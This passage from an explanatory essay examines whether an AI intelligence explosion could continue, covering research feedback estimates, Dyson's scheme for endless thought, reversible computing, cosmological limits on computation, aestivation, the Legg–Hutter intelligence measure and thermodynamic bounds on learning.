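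The evidence is poor on how much doubling software efficiency would increase research effort. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model the company released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies that doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by only about 48%. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

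Reasonable changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. One of the listed estimates is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over the whole period. If the fourfold gain had all come during the last eight points, it would amount to 19% per point.

However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. In a note for the research organisation METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

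Measurements within a single company could also miss part of the feedback. In Burtsev's model, companies whose own reproduction numbers are below 1 can produce an explosion together. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and ideas passing from each to the other add 0.4, the combined number is 1.1.

Even an accurate measurement would show only how strong the feedback is now. Ord points out that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole growth law, including how it behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached. Growth could therefore stall later even if the feedback is strong now, or explode later even if it is weak now.

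### Whether a new paradigm would end the plateau

The main reply to this view is that such plateaus may be temporary. If silicon chips or neural networks reach their limits, someone may invent a replacement, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. A new invention can't lift a limit set by the laws of physics.

In Burtsev's model, growth could resume abruptly. When capability reaches 0.9 of the limit in his strongest scenario, R is 0.75 and the explosion is dying out. If a discovery then raises the limit from 1 to 1.5, R jumps to 4.5 and a new explosion begins. He therefore cautions against treating the limit of one paradigm as final. A plateau far above the human level would also leave many very capable machines free to search for the next paradigm.

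This reply is more convincing about silicon chips, since physics allows much better hardware, than about a general ceiling on intelligence, since new hardware would not make every chaotic system predictable or every game winnable. Resuming growth also requires someone to find a new paradigm and be willing and able to build it. A system that stalled because it couldn't tell good research from bad might need that same ability to start growing again.

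Growth could level off below the physical limit even if discoveries never stopped. If each new paradigm raised the ceiling half as much as the one before, all the later ones together would add only as much as the first. Anyone who expects growth to reach physical limits therefore has to claim that new paradigms will keep arriving and that their benefits won't shrink too quickly.

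## The view that computation need never end

The limits described so far cap how fast a civilisation can compute or how capable it can become. A civilisation could stay within them and still perform an unlimited number of operations if it lasted for ever and never ran out of energy. Whether this is possible depends on how little energy an operation can use and on how the universe will change over periods far longer than the lifetimes of stars.

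### Dyson's scheme

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that living beings could think forever on a finite store of energy if they cooled and slowed down along with the universe.

Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so beings could exchange flesh for something that works in the cold. He also assumed a scaling law. Under this law, if every energy in a copy of a creature were a tenth of the original, and the copy were kept at a tenth of the temperature, it would be alive and have the same experiences, only ten times more slowly. Dyson thought the basic equation of quantum mechanics made the law plausible, but he knew of no experiment that could test it.

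Under this law, the beings think at a rate proportional to their temperature T. Each thought processes a fixed number of bits, which takes energy proportional to T. The beings therefore need power proportional to T². If they halve their temperature, they think half as fast on a quarter of the power.

Steady cooling would then seem to be enough. If T falls with time t as t^(−p), the total number of thoughts is proportional to ∫ t^(−p) dt and the total energy to ∫ t^(−2p) dt. When ½ < p ≤ 1, the number of thoughts grows without limit while the energy stays finite.

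However, the beings must also get rid of their heat. Dyson showed that the maximum power an object with a given number of electrons can radiate is proportional to T³. As T falls, this limit shrinks faster than the heat the beings produce, so below some temperature they would overheat. A society that never slept would therefore have a minimum temperature and a minimum power, and it would eventually use up its energy.

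Dyson's solution was hibernation. The beings are awake for only a fraction g of the time, but their radiators give off heat all the time. Their average rate of thought is then proportional to gT, and their average power to gT². If g and T both fall as t^(−α), then

total thoughts ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt, which is infinite if α ≤ ½,

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−3α) dt, which is finite if α > ⅓.

As an example, Dyson took α = 3/8. The number of thoughts then grows as t^(1/4), without end. If the society starts with power P₀ when the age of the universe is t₀, the energy it uses over all future time is

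P₀ ∫ (t/t₀)^(−9/8) dt = 8P₀t₀,

where the integral runs from t₀ to infinity. This is only eight times what the society would use if it ran at its starting power for as long as the universe had already existed. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, Dyson put the total at 6 × 10³⁰ joules. He compared this to eight hours of the Sun's output, though it is closer to four.

The table follows his example, which starts at 300 K with one thought a second. It uses his round figure of 10¹⁸ for the constant that sets the number of thoughts.

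| Age of the universe | Temperature | Average time per thought | Thoughts so far | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present age | 300 K | 1 second | 0 | 100% |
| 10⁴ times as old | 9.5 K | 17 minutes | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 32% |
| 10⁸ times | 0.3 K | 12 days | 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 10¹⁶ times | 0.0003 K | 32,000 years | 10²² | 1% |
| 10²⁴ times | 3 × 10⁻⁷ K | 32 billion years | 10²⁴ | 0.1% |

### An endless total from a falling rate

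Dyson's beings would think forever, but their rate of thought would fall from the start, as t^(−3/4). Their total amount of thought would still grow without limit. An intelligence explosion requires the rate to rise, so the scheme would not sustain one even if it worked. A machine running forever at a constant speed would also do an unlimited amount of computation, so an unlimited total is not evidence of growth in speed.

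The beings would not feel any slower, because their clocks and their thoughts would slow down together. Dyson later described radio contact between distant societies in similar terms, with the number of bits per second always falling but always enough time to wait for the rest of the message.

The scheme also does not allow unlimited growth in the size or complexity of the society. The energy needed is proportional to complexity, and Dyson calculated that a galaxy could support a society about 10²⁴ times as complex as ours.

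Memory is also a difficulty, because a finite number of atoms can hold only a finite digital memory. Beings who lived for ever would have to keep erasing their past to make room for new experience. Dyson found this unsatisfactory and suggested analog memory, which stores information in a continuous quantity such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, they could measure the angle to more digits. But the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in the age of the universe adds the same small amount of memory.

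### Computing without erasing

Dyson's beings use energy for every bit they process. Reversible computers could avoid using most of this energy, since Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information.

An ordinary AND gate is one such operation, but a reversible gate can compute the same result. The Toffoli gate, the standard example, acts on three bits, a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c only if both are 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as "a AND b". Because the gate also keeps a and b, no information is lost, and applying it again restores the original three bits. Networks of these gates can carry out any logical calculation.

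Such a calculation leaves behind many intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy it had saved. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes the standard remedy. The computer runs the calculation forwards and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards until only the input and the copied answer remain. In principle, energy is needed only to prepare the input and record the answer.

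The simplest version takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary calculation, and at the halfway point it needs enough memory to hold a record of every step so far. Programmers can save memory by dividing the calculation into stages and clearing the record after each one, but the computer then has to repeat some of the work.

Speed has a price as well. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that in the most realistic models of reversible computing, driving the machine forwards at a finite speed causes something like friction. The entropy this produces per operation is inversely proportional to τ, the time the operation takes. Running more slowly therefore saves energy, but it also gives errors more time to occur. If errors occur at a constant rate, the total entropy per operation has the form

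a/τ + bτ,

where a measures the friction and b the rate of errors. This is smallest when τ = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). A machine with any friction and any errors therefore has a best speed, and even at that speed each operation has a cost above zero.

Sandberg and colleagues explain that a computer can put off using energy to correct an error by moving the faulty bit into spare memory, but it must erase that memory before reusing it. Colder machines with larger and heavier memory elements make fewer errors, because heat and quantum tunnelling are less likely to flip a bit. In tunnelling, a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. These changes make both kinds of error rarer but don't eliminate either.

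Reversible computing could therefore get many more operations out of a given amount of energy, but not an unlimited number. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula for how much erasure errors require, a machine that makes one mistake in 10¹⁵ operations must erase one bit about every 2 × 10¹³ operations.

Even a flawless reversible machine that ran forever could have only a limited number of different thoughts. With n bits of memory, it has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it receives nothing from outside and never merges two states into one, it must eventually return to its starting state and repeat itself exactly. The repetition would take a long time to begin, since even 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the cosmologists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue that any being that observes the world with a finite memory must eventually erase something,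 and they doubt that reshuffling the same data forever would count as life.

### A universe that stops cooling

Dyson's sum requires the universe to cool without limit. In 1998, almost twenty years after his paper, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The usual explanation is dark energy, which fills all of space. If its density stays constant, as in the simplest theory, distances between galaxies will eventually grow as e^(Ht), where t is time and H is a constant rate of expansion.

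In such a universe, more distant objects recede faster. Beyond the cosmic horizon, at a distance of c/H or roughly 14 billion light-years, they recede faster than light, and no signal they send from there can ever reach us. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in about 150 billion years, the expansion will have stretched light from galaxies outside our local supercluster by a factor of about 5,000, and by the same factor again in each further 150 billion years. After a little more than two trillion years, nobody here could detect those galaxies.

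The horizon also has a temperature, for much the same reason that a black hole does:

T = ħH/2πk ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K.

The radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 K, will cool to this level in about 1.4 trillion years, according to Sandberg and colleagues. In *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, Ćirković and Radujkov expect other sources of radiation to delay the final temperature for much longer, but they agree that no further cooling will follow. A refrigerator could make a computer colder than its surroundings, but only by using energy. The horizon's radiation can't supply that energy, because cooling an object takes more energy than anyone could recover as the radiation warmed it again.

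A minimum temperature makes Dyson's sum finite. Dyson estimates that a society as complex as humanity processes about 10³³ bits per thought. At the horizon temperature, each thought requires at least 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. His 6 × 10³⁰ joules would then be enough for at most about 2 × 10⁵⁰ thoughts, however long the society slept between them. At one thought a second, that is still about 7 × 10⁴² years of experience. The society in his example would not reach the horizon temperature until the universe was about 10⁸⁵ times its present age. Krauss and Starkman themselves suggest that such limits may be of more philosophical than practical interest.

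They also describe problems that would arise even if the universe cooled for ever. Hibernating beings need something to wake them. An alarm clock produces heat, so it has a minimum working temperature, and it will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. In many expanding universes, a finite object would receive only a finite number of background photons over all time and would lose thermal contact with its surroundings. Sandberg and colleagues note that this last problem disappears in an accelerating universe, because the horizon's radiation never fades.

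Krauss and Starkman's most general argument comes from quantum mechanics. A finite system of fixed size has a gap between its two lowest energy levels. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the system can hardly absorb or emit any energy, so it can't process information.

Dyson replied to this argument in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001). He accepted it for digital life, which stores information in discrete states separated by fixed gaps, but rejected it for analog life, such as a cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud would expand as it cooled, and the number of quantum states available to each grain would grow as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so no fixed gap would ever shut it down. He reported that he had argued with Krauss and Starkman for two years without settling the matter.

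This is a reasonable answer to the argument about energy gaps, but it doesn't help in an accelerating universe. Analog beings there would face the same minimum temperature, and if their cloud grew as large as the horizon, its parts would lose contact with one another.

### The bound on all future computation

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), estimated how much information a single observer in an accelerating universe could ever process. They began with the energy the observer could collect.

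Suppose that the observer sends out self-replicating machines in every direction at almost the speed of light. When a machine finds matter, it turns all of it into radiation and beams the radiation home. Let x be the present distance of the matter as a fraction of c/H. Radiation from matter beyond x = ½ never gets home, because the machines take too long to reach it. The expansion also stretches the radiation on its way back, and only a fraction

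(1 − 2x)/(1 − x)

of its energy arrives. For matter a quarter of the way to the horizon, this is two-thirds.

Adding up the energy from all distances out to x = ½, Krauss and Starkman found that the observer could collect 1/64 of the energy of the matter now inside the horizon:

E = Ωc⁵/(128GH) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

Here Ω is matter's share of the total energy density, about 0.3. They then divided E by kT ln 2, the least energy needed to process a bit at the horizon temperature, and got 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits over the whole future.

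The energy figure seems a little low. Their sum accounts for matter thinning out as the universe expands, but not for the growth of the regions that contain it. With both effects included, the fraction is about 1/22. They also note that accounting for the present mixture of matter and dark energy, instead of assuming purely exponential expansion, would roughly double E. Together these corrections raise the limit by a factor of about six, which hardly matters for a number with 121 digits.

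Computing on site and sending back only the answers would avoid losing energy in transit. But each machine would have a limited time before its results could no longer reach home. That time is (1/H) ln[(1 − x)/x], where H is the expansion rate and x is the machine's distance as a fraction of the distance to the horizon. For matter a quarter of the way to the horizon, it is about 15 billion years. Krauss and Starkman estimate that this method would process only about a sixth as many bits as sending the energy home.

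They conclude that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years. Computing power that started from a single bit would reach the limit after 399 doublings, which would take 598 years at 18 months each. Real computing power started far above one bit, so it would reach the limit sooner.

The figure of 10¹²⁰ applies to one observer, so it is less universal than the title of their paper suggests. The universe may contain many regions that can never contact one another, each with its own limit. The figure also assumes that every bit uses the full kT ln 2 of energy, although a reversible computer could perform many operations for each bit it erased. The number of erasures would still be finite, and so would the number of operations if errors never stopped completely.

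### Waiting for the cold

If erasing a bit takes less energy as the universe cools, a civilisation might save its energy for later. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. The energy needed to erase a bit falls by a factor of about 10³⁰ between now and the time when the background reaches the horizon temperature. Ćirković and Radujkov estimate that converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would provide enough for about 7 × 10⁶⁹ erasures at today's background temperature. At the horizon temperature, the same energy would be enough for about 10¹⁰⁰.

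Sandberg and colleagues proposed aestivation as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a large, old universe. Perhaps early civilisations claimed large regions of space and are now dormant, waiting for the universe to cool. They would have to settle their internal disagreements, defend their territory for a trillion years and leave hardly any visible trace. The minimum temperature helps the argument in one respect, because if the universe cooled for ever, civilisations would always gain by waiting a little longer and would never have a reason to start computing.

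Even after the wait, a civilisation would do best to compute slowly. It has to radiate its waste heat, so using more power makes it hotter, and each erasure then takes more energy. For a given store of energy, the total number of erasures is proportional to P^(−1/4), where P is the power. To get ten times as many erasures, it has to use its energy 10,000 times more slowly. The table gives Sandberg and colleagues' three examples, for a civilisation that uses the ordinary matter of a whole supercluster of galaxies.

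| Working temperature | Power | Approximate duration | Total erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ watts | 10³³ years | 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ watts | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ |
| Nearly 10⁻³⁰ K | 10⁻⁷⁵ watts | 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ |

Their paper gives 10⁸⁰ for the first case, but the power, temperature and duration imply 10⁹⁰. In the last case, the civilisation would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing each bit. As in Dyson's scheme, the case with the slowest rate has the largest total.

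Bennett and colleagues object that the argument depends on the assumption that a civilisation must release its waste heat into the background radiation. A computer erases bits by using up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory at any temperature, and the universe is still full of systems far from maximum entropy.

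Suppose, for example, that a civilisation has a kilogram of water at 360 K and another at 300 K. An ideal engine running between them could power the erasure of bits and put the resulting entropy into the cooler water, until both reached 330 K. The civilisation could erase about 3.6 × 10²⁴ bits this way, which is the total increase in the water's entropy divided by k ln 2. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the background radiation, so waiting a trillion years wouldn't increase it.

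Part of the original argument survives. Once a civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature, T_R, the only difference left to exploit is between that matter and the colder background. If the matter has heat capacity C and the background is at temperature T, the number of bits it can erase is

N = (C/k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)].

When T is very low, N is nearly proportional to 1/T, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. At this stage, a civilisation should insulate its matter and wait, rather than use each small drop in the background temperature as it comes. Using the small drops would gain it almost nothing, because halving their size doubles their number but divides the gain from each one by four.

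But this stage would begin only after a civilisation had gained control of all the matter within reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Bennett and colleagues add that even inert matter would be useful before then, because it could enclose some of the background radiation and serve as a new reservoir. Civilisations therefore have reason to be active now, which makes aestivation a poor explanation for why we see no sign of them. Bennett and colleagues are also unsure whether the remaining advantage of waiting would survive in a more realistic model, with imperfect insulation and ever fewer photons to carry heat away.

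### Proposals that need new physics

In *The Intelligent Universe*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002) expects intelligence to become powerful enough to "trump cosmology". He means that it could prevent events that would otherwise happen, without breaking the laws of physics, and he compares this to people deflecting an asteroid. He predicts that intelligence will nearly saturate the matter and energy of the solar system in the twenty-second century and then spread outwards.

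How fast intelligence spreads depends on whether anything can get around the speed of light. Kurzweil suggests that a superior intelligence might find shortcuts such as wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant parts of space. In that case, he thinks it could fill the whole universe within 300 years. He assumes computing power grows a thousandfold every decade, or by a factor of 10⁹⁰ over 300 years, and compares this with Lloyd's estimate that the universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits.

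Kurzweil stresses that the shortcuts are a conjecture. Without them, nothing that left the Earth today could be more than 300 light-years away by then, and the galaxy alone is about 100,000 light-years across. He also assumes that the growth trend would continue for three centuries, and much of the argument over physical limits is about whether it could. Even if he were right, the explosion would end when the universe was full.

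Other proposals are at least as speculative. Krauss and Starkman mention creating "baby universes" and moving information into them, but call such ideas vastly more speculative than anything else they discuss. Dyson asked whether intelligent beings could break open a universe that was going to collapse, so that part of it would keep expanding, and said he didn't know. No established theory shows how to do any of this.

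Changing dark energy would be the most direct way to remove the minimum temperature, but Sandberg and colleagues think this is unlikely to be possible. Any change would start in one place and spread no faster than light, so it would never reach the whole universe. Dark energy also makes up about 68% of all energy, so even a small difference between regions could release enough ordinary energy to destroy whoever caused it.

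Dark energy might instead change on its own. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) notes that the fate of intelligence depends on how dark energy behaves over time, and that life cannot last forever in most of the competing models. If dark energy grew denser, the horizon temperature would rise and the limits on computation would be much stricter than in Krauss and Starkman's main result. If it faded to nothing, the temperature could fall without limit and Dyson's sum could become infinite again, though the problems of broken alarm clocks and finite memory would remain. By 2025, the DESI galaxy survey had reported signs that dark energy is weakening, but the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery.

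## Whether a limit on computation is a limit on intelligence

Physics limits how much a machine can compute, but the argument for a stable end state requires a limit on what the machine can do, which doesn't automatically follow. Intelligence might stop rising while computing power is still growing, or keep rising after computing power has levelled off.

### Games with a best possible player

Hutter imagines a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. The game has 5,478 positions, and a player who makes no mistakes never loses. Once a computer plays perfectly, making it a billion times faster would let it finish sooner but not play better. A speed explosion therefore couldn't raise intelligence in this world past a ceiling unrelated to physics.

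Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody has found it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, write that even a superintelligence won't be able to play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search too many possible games. Hutter, one of their co-authors, had earlier suggested that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player.

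Whether a limit on computation rules out perfect play in a game depends on the method used. Chess has far more possible games than positions, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. There are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a table that marked each one as a win, loss or draw would take about 8 × 10⁴⁴ bits. At one bit per atomic nucleus, it would fit into a thousandth of the Moon's mass. Perfect chess is therefore infeasible today but may be possible for a civilisation that turns planets into computers. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions, while Krauss and Starkman's limit on all the bits one observer could ever process is about 10¹²⁰, so perfect Go would need a method that avoids examining almost all of the positions.

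In tic-tac-toe the game itself limits skill, while in Go a limit on computation probably does. But falling short of perfect play may not matter much. Genewein and colleagues point out that programs can play extremely well using rules of thumb and approximations, which take far less computation than perfect play.

### A score for general intelligence

To extend the idea of a best player beyond games, Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is

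Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ, with its rules and rewards, that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Because the weights add up to at most 1, the score also lies between 0 and 1.

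AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter expects competing machines to approach, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K). After each observation, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. A specialised agent may do better in a particular environment, but no agent has a higher weighted average across all of them.

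No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI must consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which would run forever without producing an answer. Real programs can approximate it, but according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power to make steady gains.

Under this definition, intelligence has a ceiling even with unlimited computation. Hutter writes that, at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible. But he suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in intelligence score could decide which agents survived or gained power.

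The formula shows how this could happen. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long has a weight of 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If two agents do equally well everywhere else, but one always succeeds in this environment and the other always fails, their scores differ by less than 10⁻³⁰. A program that simulated a chip factory would be much longer than 100 bits, so being able to run such a factory might add almost nothing to an agent's score.

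The weights also depend on the programming language. A language that made the factory's description 100 bits shorter would multiply its weight by 10³⁰. Mathematicians often ignore such differences because they don't affect the theory's long-run results, but Genewein and colleagues accept that the differences may matter in practice. AIXI is therefore a real ceiling within the theory, but we can infer little from it about how much power an agent could gain in our world. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of the scale, though he says he can't rule it out.

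### How the choice of scale creates or removes a ceiling

Whether intelligence has a ceiling can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that perfect chess play has intelligence I = 1, and that the best program at time t has intelligence I = t. At t = 1 the program plays perfectly and stops improving. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same program's intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1. Hutter prefers the original scale, because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5, and perfect play doesn't seem infinitely better than either.

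Ord gives a similar example from engineering. Engineers often measure a system by its mean time between failures. As the system's reliability approaches 100%, this time goes to infinity, though nothing impossible has happened. Ord compares this to a "coordinate singularity" in physics, an infinity that comes from the way physicists describe something and disappears when they describe it differently.

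If failures are independent and we count steps instead of hours, the average number of steps per failure is 1/(1 − I), the same formula as in the chess example, except that I is now the reliability. The table also shows the chance of finishing a job in which 1,000 steps must all succeed.

| Reliability of each step | Average steps per failure | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Practically zero |
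| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 100% | Infinite | 100% |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% can raise a long job's chance of success from almost zero to more than a third, even though the rate per step appears to be levelling off. For long jobs, the scale that goes to infinity can therefore be more informative than the one that levels off. For a single step, the improvement is only 0.9 percentage points.

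Some changes of scale affect only the shape of the growth curve. Chess programs usually have Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Progress that is linear in Elo is therefore exponential in odds, and Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description. If either measure grew without limit, so would the other. By contrast, time between failures can grow without limit even though reliability can't exceed 100%.

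Ord applies the same caution to METR's time horizon, which measures how long skilled people take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. An infinite horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test. The system might still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work.

### Better software on fixed hardware

Limits on computation would restrict intelligence much less if better software could keep raising intelligence on the same machines. Hutter thinks software improvements alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion. He imagines a virtual society whose computing power never grows, though its members can easily copy things, direct their own evolution and invent new technologies. He compares most of the resulting changes to those in a real society that discovers or runs out of a natural resource.

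Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who modelled self-improving software in 2025, accept that a fixed stock of hardware can run only finitely many different algorithms, which limits how intelligent any system on it could be. They expect progress to slow as software approaches that limit, but they see no good reason to place it just above the first AI systems that can replace human AI researchers. They argue that humans are probably just the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and that people still gain from larger populations, specialisation and culture. They also compare the computation that machines and humans need for learning, a comparison also used in the estimate of 13 orders of magnitude for software.

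Counting the possible programs can't settle whether a limit on computation is a limit on intelligence, because the count doesn't show how good the best program is. One gigabyte of memory has 2^(8,000,000,000) possible contents, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. But a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe needs only a tiny fraction of that memory, and no other program can play better.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an explosion. Ord notes that recent models of self-improvement often measure AI's efficiency rather than its intelligence, and he calls the result a "labour explosion". If software became 1,000 times more efficient, chips that had run 10,000 AI researchers could run 10 million of the same ability. Hutter could accept this and still deny that intelligence had exploded, since he doubts that producing the same results faster makes a program more intelligent.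 Ord regards such models as a lower bound, because AI could also work on its intelligence.

The answer then depends partly on whether a large group is more intelligent than its members. Hutter observes that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and the quality of the result. Genewein and colleagues, however, think millions of human-level AI systems could together become superintelligent, though they don't know for which kinds of problem.

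Past progress supports Eth and Davidson's view, but only weakly. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match a leading 2012 image-recognition system has fallen by a factor of about three each year, and that estimates for modern AI reach a factor of about six. Software has therefore improved a great deal without relying on better chips. However, the researchers who improved it had more computing power for experiments every year, and these figures measure only the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

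A better test would give AI researchers a fixed set of computers for everything, including their experiments, and measure whether each round of improvement was smaller than the last. It would also have to distinguish new abilities from old ones that now need less computation. The results would support Hutter if the machines only gained efficiency, and Eth and Davidson if the machines kept solving problems that no earlier program could solve even with much more time.

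### What the known limits rule out

*From AGI to ASI* defines superintelligence as the ability to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. As a rough standard, it suggests tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. It then lists limits that would apply even to such a system, including the physical limits on computation, the time needed to move matter and build things, and the impossibility of measuring the world exactly. Other limits are mathematical. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

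Several of these limits would remain even if computing power were infinite. A five-year medical trial would still take five years unless someone could simulate the patients accurately enough to replace it. Hutter makes the related point that an agent running faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation but doesn't get more observations. There may be a limit to what it can work out from those it has.

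Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing can't form fundamentally new concepts. They imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. If so, the model would need experience of the world, which faster chips wouldn't provide.

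The evidence for this barrier is mixed. The same paper cites hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced by AI, many with proofs that a computer can check. These suggest that AI can go beyond what people have written, but proving a new theorem doesn't necessarily require a new concept, and mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. Genewein and colleagues add that even if the barrier kept individual systems near the human level, large groups of them might still far exceed that level.

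They admit that their list of limits doesn't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. A proof that no computer can solve a problem exactly may have little practical importance if a good approximation takes little computation. To rule out an ability, theorists would have to show that good approximations are infeasible too, and they know much less about the limits of approximation. For many problems, running the programs may be the only way to find out how good an approximation can be.

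### The energy cost of learning and control

Energy would limit intelligence more directly if learning or acting itself required a minimum amount of energy. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) combines Landauer's limit with formal models of machine intelligence to derive lower bounds on the energy an intelligent system uses. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) scores a system by a weighted sum of its performance on a finite list of tasks, which is a limited version of the Legg–Hutter score that researchers can calculate. The paper gives one minimum energy for running a system and another for training or repairing it. Both are based on Landauer's limit for each erased bit, multiplied by a factor of at least 1 for the inefficiency of the hardware.

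Such a bound gives the energy needed for a given number of erasures. Turning it into a limit on intelligence also requires knowing how many erasures a given score takes, which depends on the tasks and on the best algorithms for them.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, count the bits of information that a system newly stores in memory about its environment. They argue that a system that reuses its memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it gains, the same minimum that Landauer's limit sets for erasing a bit. At 300 K, it can therefore gain at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. They reason that a system learns about the world only through its data, so it can't store more information about the world than about the data. In standard thermodynamic models of learning, storing each bit about the data releases at least kT ln 2 of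 heat on average, if the memory's own entropy doesn't change over the cycle.

The bound fails if someone else supplies blank memory, because a reversible computer can copy bits into it while releasing almost no heat. Preparing more blank memory uses the energy that the copying saved.

Takahashi and Hayashi measure control similarly, by how many different outcomes a system can reliably bring about. A robot that can choose freely among eight outcomes has three bits of control. They expect control to require about the same minimum energy as learning, so the two would compete for the same energy. They offer this combined limit as a rough yardstick, and it depends on simplifying assumptions.

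They compare two small language models as an example of how to report efficiency, and find that the larger one gains about 0.1 bits for each extra joule of training. This figure can't be compared directly with the limit, because it measures how much better the model predicts a test of a billion tokens (words or parts of words), and a test twice as long would double it. The model's size gives a firmer estimate. Its roughly one billion parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold at most 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, and they estimate that training took 7.3 × 10⁹ joules. The model therefore learned at most about two bits per joule, some 20 orders of magnitude below the limit.

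At the limit, filling a memory of 10²⁵ bits, or one bit for every atomic nucleus in a kilogram, would take 29,000 joules, the food energy in less than two grams of sugar. A machine could therefore, in principle, store enormous amounts of knowledge using very little energy. It would still have to find information worth storing, and Takahashi and Hayashi themselves note that knowing more doesn't guarantee success at achieving goals.

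Diminishing returns are a much closer constraint. A common formula for the prediction error of a language model trained with computing power C is

error = E₀ + aC^(−α),

where E₀ is the error that would remain however large C became. If α were 0.05, for example, halving the rest of the error would take about a million times as much computation. An increase of 33 orders of magnitude would divide it by 45. Here, too, the importance of the gain depends on the scale. A small drop in prediction error might make no difference to most tasks but be enough to make a long one possible.

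### Knowledge that grows after computing power stops

A machine that has stopped getting faster can still keep the results of its work and add to them every year. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture. Human genes have changed slowly, but people have become far more capable by accumulating books, tools and scientific theories. An AI system can similarly save a proof or a useful program and never have to work it out again.

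A system can also learn from its own results without any change in design. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, kept the same basic design while it trained by playing against itself. Each round of games improved its judgement of positions and moves, which made the next round better. It reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Stored experience can therefore make a large difference, at least where results are easy to check.

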